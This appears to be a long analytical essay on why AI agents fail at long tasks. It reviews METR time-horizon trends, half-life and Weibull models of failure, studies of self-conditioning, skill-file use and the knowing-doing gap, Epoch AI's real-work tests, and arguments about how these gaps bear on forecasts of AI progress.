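Outside analysts have found further weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' progress in 2025 fell in the range of one to four hours, where the original collection had only 14 tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

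Equal percentage increases in a model's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks were for AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

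### A half-life for agents

Human time can also replace steps in the p^n model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means the amount of work a person does in a minute. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where *T* is its 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so *T* is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean that it can do two.

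This model has one free parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon should be

ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

for every agent. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, 90% of the time on tasks of 9 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of only 52 seconds.

The measured ratios are roughly this size but vary. Ord took the first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Kwa and colleagues, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's later figures for the same model. The numbers for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum post about METR's GPT-5 report.

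| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 estimate) | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2026 estimate) | about 55 min | about 20 min | about 2.8 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 |

The two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie on opposite sides of 3.1. METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure in March 2026, which may explain the change. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 date from before the correction. METR also reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratio reflects the curve's steepness and isn't a separate measurement of success at 80%. I wouldn't reject a constant failure rate based on this table.

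Ord found that the half-life formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, but he compared them only by eye. The formula fitted people's results badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% chance of success at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, which understates the discrepancy.) People may be better at repairing early mistakes, but the group also varied in ability, and the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

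### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Later analyses used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where *s* sets the time scale. If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *κ* is below 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Values of 0.6 to 0.9 would put the ratio of the two horizons between 3.5 and 6.6, a range that includes the figures for o3 and GPT-5. Ord accepted the result in 2026 and withdrew his hypothesis, concluding that agents' failure rates fall in the course of a task.

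Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow either, because METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't track an agent through one. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks are difficult, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the 45%, giving only 20%. The actual figure is higher because the agent still completes most of the easy eight-hour tasks, though it fails nearly all the difficult ones. An analyst who saw only the average would think that the agent had become less likely to fail as it worked.

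In a 2025 footnote, Ord raised the possibility that tasks of similar length differ greatly, and METR's repeated runs show that they do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time.

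Repeated runs can also help separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult four-hour task, so the horizon for succeeding four times in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves seemed to show.

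Even that reading requires the first hour of a four-hour task to be no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested something similar in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When asked for twice as many steps, the models were less accurate on the steps that both versions had in common. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the longer task put in the prompt. An agent may therefore do worse on long tasks from the start rather than deteriorate along the way, and final results alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

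The half-life is still a useful rough rule for how success rates fall as METR's tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain much about what goes wrong during a single task.

### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

Sinha and colleagues studied the steps directly with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. For example, if "river" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the correct totals after those two words are 34 and 22. Because the model is told which words to look up and given their values, almost all its failures are failures of execution rather than of planning or knowledge.

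The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to give each total without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69.

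Larger models completed considerably more steps correctly than smaller ones, and the benefit didn't appear to shrink as models grew. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because the prompt contains all the knowledge the task needs. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may have several internal circuits for the same operation, whose errors partly cancel out. But combining several answers from a smaller model didn't produce the same gain, so this explanation remains a guess. The result does fit the view that scale makes existing skills more reliable, since a small model that gets the first step right already has the skill, and a larger one can repeat it more times.

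Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, even when the researchers judged each turn only by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's earlier mistakes. To separate them, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

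When all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and they found signs of it in more realistic agent tasks too, including GAIA. One would expect the effect after pretraining, since a column of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum.

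However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed to complete 15 flawless turns, because it starts only after the first mistake, when the run has already failed. It matters more in ordinary work, where an agent could still correct an early mistake but becomes more likely to make others.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the setup also deleted their earlier reasoning from the record, and they didn't refer back to their old answers. Hiding the old turns also helped models without reasoning, whereas telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Changing what the harness shows the model may therefore be part of the remedy.

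Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not add even four when it had to answer immediately, but DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model and was trained to reason, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the p^n model, these lengths correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, which a test of single additions would hardly have distinguished.

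A running total is an unusually pure test because it has one correct plan, whereas an agent fixing a program can choose among many plans, some with more steps or riskier steps. A model also doesn't strictly need a long chain of steps to add a list of numbers in one turn, because it could add parts of the list separately and combine the results.

### Uneven steps and repaired mistakes

The steps of most real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time, but the remaining step only half the time. It completes the task 45% of the time. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise this to only 50%, while making the hard step as reliable as the others would raise it to 90%. If the agent entirely lacks the skill that the hard step needs, it will fail the task however reliable it is on the other steps.

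Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It gets 90% of its steps right on average. At that accuracy, janus's agent almost never finished, but this one completes 90% of its 100-step tasks. Predicting success on a long task therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed as well as the accuracy per step.

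The most important assumption is probably that an agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Learning to catch and fix mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many.

But checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking models to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones. If the agent in this example also ruined one correct step in 200, it would complete 55% of the tasks. If it ruined one in 100, it would complete only 33%, less than it would without checking.

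Agents can fix their own mistakes during METR's test runs, so a longer time horizon can reflect fewer mistakes or better recovery from them. Ord thought his half-life model, if correct, would suggest that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering. Kwa and colleagues counted better adaptation to mistakes among the main reasons for progress. These views are compatible, because agents' ability to recover could have improved a great deal and still been weak.

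Software makes it relatively easy for an agent to recover from mistakes. A failed test or an error message shows the agent that something is wrong even if it doesn't doubt its own work, and many long programming tasks consist largely of finding and fixing faults. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that required judgment. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Poor judgment alone could explain that result, but an agent designing an evaluation also gets no error message when it makes a bad early choice.

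## Do models recognise when a skill is needed?

An agent that overlooks a useful method gets no error message, and its finished work rarely shows what it left out. The omission is easier to detect if the method is in its own file, because a log then records whether the agent opened it. Developers already give agents many such files, which they call *skills*, although each is a document and not an ability of the model.

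### Opening the right file

A skill file describes a procedure for one kind of task, including when it applies, what steps to take, which tools to use and what to avoid. At first the harness usually shows the agent only the file's name and a short description. The agent has to decide the file is relevant and open it to read the rest.

In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this decision separately from what the agent does next. They chose 79 real skill files from public code repositories and two earlier tests, and wrote 177 tasks in nine fields, including software, databases and business analysis. Each task falls within the scope of one file, but the request doesn't mention the file's procedure.

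Much of the advice in a typical skill file is what a strong model would do anyway, so following it is weak evidence that the model used the file. Han and colleagues therefore tried to score only requirements that a strong model would miss without the file. For example, any competent programmer knows that a web service should limit how many requests it accepts, but a file might require a specific numerical limit for each user rather than for each internet address.

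The score for one task is

score = T × (0.7C + 0.3B).

*T* (trigger) is 1 if the agent opened the right file and 0 if it didn't. *C* (compliance) is the share of required steps it carried out, and *B* (boundary) is the share of prohibitions it respected, both weighted by importance. An agent that carries out 60% of the steps and respects 70% of the prohibitions scores 0.63 if it opened the file and zero if it didn't. Programs checked the items they could, and GPT-5.4 judged the rest one at a time.

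Han and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The compliance figures below cover only tasks where the model opened the right file.

| Model | Trigger, Claude Code | Compliance, Claude Code | Trigger, Codex | Compliance, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 63% | 97% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 61% | 84% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 64% | 88% | 63% |
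| MiniMax-M3 | 83% | 59% | 86% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 59% | 68% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34% | 58% | 71% | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 59% | 65% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best overall score, at only 0.613. Even the models that nearly always opened the file skipped more than a third of the required steps.

In Claude Code, the last three models in the table opened the right file on only about a third of tasks, but when they did, they followed it about as well as the leaders. Han and colleagues say these three match the compliance of models with twice their overall score, but for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the ratio is probably closer to three. The main results give GLM-5.1 an overall score of 0.267, but its trigger rate multiplied by its average score on triggered tasks is only 0.21, and another table in the paper gives 0.202. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's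 figures have the same discrepancy.

The comparison might still make these models look better than they are. They may have opened the file mainly when its name made the connection obvious, and those tasks may also have been easier. Codex provides a rough check, since the same three models opened the file about twice as often there and still carried out 53–60% of the steps. Easier tasks therefore probably explain only a small part of the result.

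The averages also imply that, in both harnesses, these three models carried out roughly 35–39% of the required steps on tasks where they never opened the file. Han and colleagues screened the steps but evidently kept many that a model can think of without the file.

### What changes the trigger rate

GPT-5.5 opened the file equally often in both harnesses. In Codex, however, its compliance was 14 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 0.559. The three models with the lowest trigger rates scored higher in Codex than in the other harness. A developer who uses one harness therefore can't rely on a ranking from the other.

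Part of the reason may be that models trigger skills differently in Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code has a special command for calling a skill, whereas Codex gives the location of the skill's file and the model opens it like any other. A model that tends to read any file the prompt mentions would trigger skills more often in Codex, even if it were no better at recognising when a skill is needed.

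In another experiment, Han and colleagues put the entire skill file in the Codex prompt from the start. Models then took up the right skill more often. The gain was largest for models that had missed it most, and for files with uninformative names such as "tdd" (test-driven development). But on tasks where a model took up the skill in both versions of the prompt, its score hardly changed, so having the full text from the start did little to help models follow the procedure.

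The number of files mattered too. Most models reliably chose the right file when it was the only one available. With ten files they missed it more often, especially the weaker models, but with 20 or 30 they did little worse than with ten. When they missed it, they usually opened no file and seldom opened a wrong one, so the difficulty was more in deciding that any file was relevant than in telling the files apart.

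A model could also have a high trigger rate because it opens files indiscriminately. To test for this, Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure, such as writing a release note about software when the file explains how to build it. The models that scored best on the ordinary tasks tended to open the file unnecessarily more often. However, the six models tested disagreed on only nine of the 53 tasks. GPT-5.5 wrongly opened the file on seven of those nine and GLM-5.1 on two, a difference of about 9 points across all 53 tasks. Their trigger rates on the ordinary tasks differed by 65 points, a gap that a general readiness to open files can hardly explain.

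Opening the file didn't always help with the task. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which a model had opened the right file and compared each with a run of the same model on the same task without any skill files. The model completed less of the task than it had without the files when its skill-use score was below about 0.5, and more when the score was above that. Han and colleagues suggest that a model which follows half a procedure commits to unfamiliar tools or formats and then doesn't finish the task. This may not be the whole explanation, because a run that broke down for an unrelated reason would also score badly on both skill use and task completion.

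### Libraries of written skills

People who build large collections of skill files usually start from a different diagnosis. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can already produce work that runs, but lack the practical knowledge to make it correct, secure and easy to maintain. For example, a program might finish without an error but still leak memory or apply the wrong statistical test. To supply that knowledge, they assembled 216,938 skills. An automatic process wrote 114,565 of them from journal articles, software repositories and other technical sources, keeping only claims that matched an exact quotation from the source. The other 102,373 came from public collections.

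A library of this kind should help a great deal if missing knowledge is the main problem, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that it will help less than its size implies, because models often don't open a relevant file even when they have only ten to choose from. A list of the whole library wouldn't even fit in a prompt, because at 30 tokens per description it would take 6.5 million tokens.

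Part of the recognising therefore has to happen outside the model. Sha and colleagues divide the library into 24 bundles. Their software detects the kind of project an agent is working on and installs the bundles that seem relevant, and the agent can then search the titles by keyword. This narrows the choice, but the agent still has to realise that it should search, and then guess a word in the title. For example, a search for "write the tests first" won't find a file called "tdd".

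### From files to skills in the weights

Both papers study skills that a model receives as text. A skill learned in training has no name in the prompt and no file to open, so a model could miss it more easily. It could also be easier to use, because a model that has seen thousands of worked integrals may start integrating by parts without first deciding to look the method up. GLM-5.1's trigger rate of 32% therefore doesn't show how often the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

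Leaving a file closed may also be sensible. The user asked for a result and didn't require a particular procedure. A capable model could reasonably expect to manage without the file, and a model that would follow it badly might do better to ignore it. By contrast, a model that guesses at the pencil problem when it could have multiplied gains only a shorter answer.

The tasks also differ in execution. To follow a file, a model has to read instructions and keep to them over many steps, whereas to multiply from memory it has to know how to multiply. Compliance of about 60% could reflect poor attention to a long document, a problem that might not affect a skill the model has practised.

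The experiments show that a model's tendency to start a procedure can vary separately from its ability to carry it out. A change of harness can double how often the model starts the procedure while hardly affecting how well it carries it out. This makes it more plausible that skills in the weights behave the same way, but testing that requires a task where the model has to supply the method itself.

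### Working out the right choice and making another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used such a task, in which a player has 50 presses to earn as much reward as possible from a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average. Pressing only the button that has given the best rewards so far is a poor strategy, because an untried button may be better.

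A standard rule for this game, called *upper confidence bound* or UCB, adds a bonus to each button's average reward and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the player learns more about the button, and in one version it is 1/√n after *n* presses. A button that has averaged 0.6 over four presses then gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, while one that gave 0.3 on its only press gets 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the rule picks the second. The player tries any unpressed buttons first.

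Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the totals and then choose. Its calculations pointed to the right button in 87% of cases, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The model both calculated and chose correctly in about 18% of all its decisions.

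Schmied and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*. It doesn't fit neatly into the division between invoking and executing, because the model started the right method and got most of the way through it, but failed at the step from calculation to action.

The gap may also have an ordinary explanation. Schmied and colleagues extracted the totals from the model's working and found the highest one themselves, so the model may have written correct numbers without comparing them properly. An untried button has no average, and a model picking the largest number from a list could easily skip an entry without one. This would be a mistake in execution, and the model would never have identified the right choice.

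Other results suggest that models tend to stick with what has already worked. Left to choose freely among ten buttons, and writing out its reasoning before each press, Gemma2 27B tried only about 65% of them in 50 presses. When the setup made it try every button at the start, it did nearly as well as the UCB rule. The model could choose sensibly among options it had information about, but it didn't gather that information on its own. Making it take this one step was enough, much as cues from a trained model brought out reasoning steps that base models already had.

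Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 on the models' own written reasoning, and both then earned more. After training, the smaller model tried about half of the ten buttons, roughly 12 percentage points more than before. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised this to 70%. Training also made the smaller model less likely to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record. When that record contained few repetitions, it picked the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%.

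The smaller model also improved at noughts and crosses. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, its average rose from −0.95 to 0, equivalent to a draw. It played this well only when the prompt listed the legal moves.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act better on what it has seen, but weaker evidence that it closes the knowing-doing gap. The 87% and 21% figures come from the 27-billion-parameter model before this training, and the main results for the trained models cover earnings and exploration but not that comparison. Gemma2 also predates the long reinforcement learning that current models receive, so the gap could be very different today.

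### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Most real work comes without a rule to apply or a list of files to consult. Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks that its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

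*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each output by the share of requirements for human staff that it met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, but this doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. A manager would have rejected each of these outputs or sent it back for changes, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

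Epoch AI published results for newer models on November 17, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). This round also covered six models, and none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the October round, Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that needed broader judgment, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

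A model may do poor work on an open-ended task because it doesn't use a skill it has. For example, it might submit its first draft of a report even though it can revise a draft when asked. It may only need to recognise that the task calls for revision, or it may also be unable to tell a better draft from a worse one. In the second case, a reminder to revise won't be enough, because the model might write three drafts and keep the wrong one.

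One failure from October is a stronger candidate for an unused skill. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Any model that can write the code for such an experiment could very probably list reasons why a run might return nothing, including a token limit. GPT-6 Astra apparently didn't look for such reasons before it drew its conclusion.

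Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, whereas a human designer made a clean and simple one. The mechanics of drawing were hardly the problem, since the same model usually produced an acceptable chart in one try on a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues had therefore removed from the test. The model may be unable to recognise what makes a chart easy to read, which would be a missing skill. Or it may know this but not apply it when it has a lot of data to show. Asking it to choose between the two charts without saying who made them would help to distinguish these explanations.

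Epoch AI's tests weren't designed to make such distinctions. With one attempt at each task, as in October, the results don't measure consistency across runs. Each model also worked under only one set of conditions. In November even the models with the best index scores fell short of the employee standard, which suggests that standard tests don't measure something that matters at work. The shortfall could come from a missing skill, poor judgment or a failure to use what the model knows.

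Epoch AI could find out more by repeating the tasks with different kinds of help. A general reminder, such as "look for faults in your setup before you interpret the results", would prompt the model to check its work but give it almost no method. If that alone fixed the token-limit mistake, the model already had the skill. Putting the full list of grading requirements in the prompt would resemble Han and colleagues' test with the whole skill file. If the model still failed, it would have a problem with execution. Success would be harder to interpret, because the list would also tell the model what Epoch AI considers good work, which a new employee has to learn on the job.

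## What does the gap imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters need to know whether models fall short of Epoch AI's employees because they lack skills or because they fail to use the skills they have, since these problems take very different amounts of time to fix. A developer can supply a missing cue in an afternoon, but a missing skill may require a larger model or a method that nobody has invented.

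Suppose an agent fails most 100-step tasks because it makes an error on about one step in a hundred. One interpretation, which we might call the *overhang* reading, is that the agent already has the skills and only needs help using them. If so, a better prompt, a new harness or a little training could remove most of these errors with the same base model, and the agent would suddenly complete most of the tasks. A forecast based on pretraining alone would miss this jump.

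The *trend* reading is that models use their skills more reliably as developers scale up pretraining and reinforcement learning. The same improvement would then take several generations of models, and extending past trends would be a sensible way to forecast it. The *absence* reading is that the agent lacks some of the skills and succeeds only on tasks that resemble its training data. It would then keep improving on those tasks but hardly improve on others. Each reading could be right about some of the skills.

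### Gains without a larger model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much developers gain from methods they apply after pretraining. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test aren't comparable, so they converted every gain into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with a new method as a model trained with compute *C′* does without it, then

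compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. In one case, researchers trained a program to pick the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Having people grade every step of the training solutions, instead of only checking the final answers, raised the share of problems solved by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

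| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
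| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They concluded that a developer should treat any measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower limit, because someone may later find a way to increase them with little compute.

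Only part of this gain came from unused skills. Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning give the model little new information, so most of their benefit must come from skills the model already had. But a calculator does the arithmetic for the model, and training with a tenth of the original compute is enough to teach it a good deal of mathematics.

The measure can also exaggerate a method's value on tests where extra training compute hardly helps. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 when measured by human raters' preferences, but no gain on many standard language tests. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because the large model in that comparison had seen too little text for its size. A different family of models gave much lower estimates. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that the gains don't multiply when developers combine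 several methods on the same task.

The best evidence that an overhang existed is that o3 later far outscored GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss. People who think a large overhang remains argue that developers move on to the next model before they have found out what the last one can do. The obvious reply is that reinforcement learning at o3's scale and larger has already brought out most of the skills that were easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task that developers train on.

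Researchers could estimate the overhang, the skill that models have but don't reliably use, by giving a leading model from a year ago better prompts, tools and light training, then comparing it with today's best models. If it still falls far short, the overhang is small. Models probably have more left to gain on messy work without automatic scoring, because developers have had less to train on there.

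### Light training as an early warning

If light training brings out a skill before prompting can, it could also help predict what the next model will do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested versions saved at different points in pretraining on exam questions, grade-school mathematics, common sense and grammar. With only a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter versions scored little better than chance on all four tests, while the larger models eventually did better.

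Fine-tuning on a task made scores start rising in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved the starting point further. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with the equation

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* the score from guessing, *E* the loss at which improvement starts, and *A* the rate of improvement after that. For example, if *E* is 1.8, *A* is 100 and *B* is 25, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25 and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 35. If fine-tuning moves *E* to 2.0, the weaker model also scores 35.

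They then fitted a second equation for how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which models should start to succeed without fine-tuning. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers predicted this loss to within 0.1 on all four tests. They could make these predictions using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to start succeeding on exam questions and mathematics, and about half of the compute needed for common sense and grammar. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year, that gives about a year's warning for exam questions and mathematics, and about six months' for common sense and grammar.

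Snell and colleagues also tried a hard programming test on which no Llama 2 model, not even the one with 70 billion parameters, solved more than 0.16% of the problems on its first attempt. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, but had no model large enough to check.

These results fit the trend reading best, since the skill appears at a predictable point as loss falls. They also allow for an overhang, because a fine-tuned model can do something that the same model can't do from a prompt. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals a skill the model already had or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused later. The most important fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples, enough to teach a model something. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills in one task.

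### The case that the skills are missing

The best-known statement of the absence reading is *A Bear Case*, which the forum writer Thane Ruthenis published in March 2025. Ruthenis argued that language models, unlike people, can't usually do a task just because they can do a very similar one. They can solve only problems whose solutions are in the training data and problems that differ very little from those. On this view, more training lets models solve more such problems but doesn't fill the gaps between them. Reinforcement learning would therefore make models reliable in particular settings, but they would fail outside them.

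On this view, models mainly lack *agency*, the ability to keep working towards a goal after the task has grown too complex for any memorised template. Ruthenis also rejected the overhang reading, arguing that nobody had managed to make models good at recognising good ideas, even though this had seemed to be the only missing piece, and easy to fix, since GPT-3.5. Ruthenis reasoned that if models had any hidden agency, the crude agent programs of early 2023 would have brought it out.

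*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a more academic version, describing models as extrapolating from their training data in directions that the prompt sets. On this account, models do much more than repeat text, but their reasoning differs from advanced human reasoning, and further training can't improve it indefinitely.

*What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?*, by Yun, Sun and Pavlick, contains evidence for both sides. Language models did badly on a range of abstract reasoning tasks when they had only the instructions. After the researchers adjusted the small part of each network that encodes the input, the models could do the tasks nearly perfectly. So the models already had most of what they needed, as the overhang reading predicts. But the improvement on one set of problems didn't always carry over to another, which is closer to what Ruthenis would expect. A developer might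 have to bring out the same skill again and again, which could take a lot of work in total even if each round takes little.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the same forum, disputed the inference from failed prompts. He expects light training to bring out a skill long before models are large enough to show it when prompted. His example was long reasoning, in which a model tries many approaches over up to 100,000 tokens and learns from each dead end to avoid similar ones. Asking a model to think step by step never produced this, but fine-tuning on a very small set of examples did.

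Ruthenis replied that the prompt "let's think step by step" had improved test scores right away, an early sign of the later skill, whereas no prompt had ever made a model a noticeably better agent. Ruthenis argued that if larger models were going to show agency, GPT-4 should have shown some.

Snell and colleagues' results support Nesov's general point, since their fine-tuned models succeeded where the same models, when only prompted, did no better than guessing. But the gap they could measure was a factor of two to four in compute, much less than the several generations of GPT models that the two participants in the exchange used as an illustration. Models have also become far better agents since then. This counts against the prediction that they would not, but it doesn't show that the skill was latent, because the improvement took extensive training.

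### What unreliable help is worth

Forecasting what models can do is not enough to predict what they will change, partly because errors can cost more than automation saves. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the example of self-driving cars on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. A self-driving car saves the driver's wage, but if it has 10 or 100 times as many accidents as a human driver, insuring it costs more than that saves.

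The same arithmetic applies in an office. Suppose a booking costs $10 when an employee makes it and 50 cents when an agent does, before counting mistakes. If the employee gets 1% of bookings wrong and each mistake costs $300, the employee's bookings cost $13 on average.

| Agent's error rate | Average cost of a booking |
|---|---|
| 8% | $24.50 |
| 4% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $3.50 |

An agent with 92% accuracy saves no money here, one with 96% saves very little, and one with 99% cuts the cost by almost three quarters. A company that tests each new model might see no benefit for years and then replace the whole process at once, even if accuracy rose smoothly. But if an employee can check each booking for $2, catch every error, and redo each bad booking for $10, even the agent with 92% accuracy costs only $3.30 a booking.

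Patel asked why such a bottleneck wouldn't stop AI from speeding up AI research too. Shulman answered that it was holding AI back at the time, but would weaken as models became more reliable and better at handling their own mistakes. He added that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the economic benefit arrives only near the end, when AI can do the whole job.

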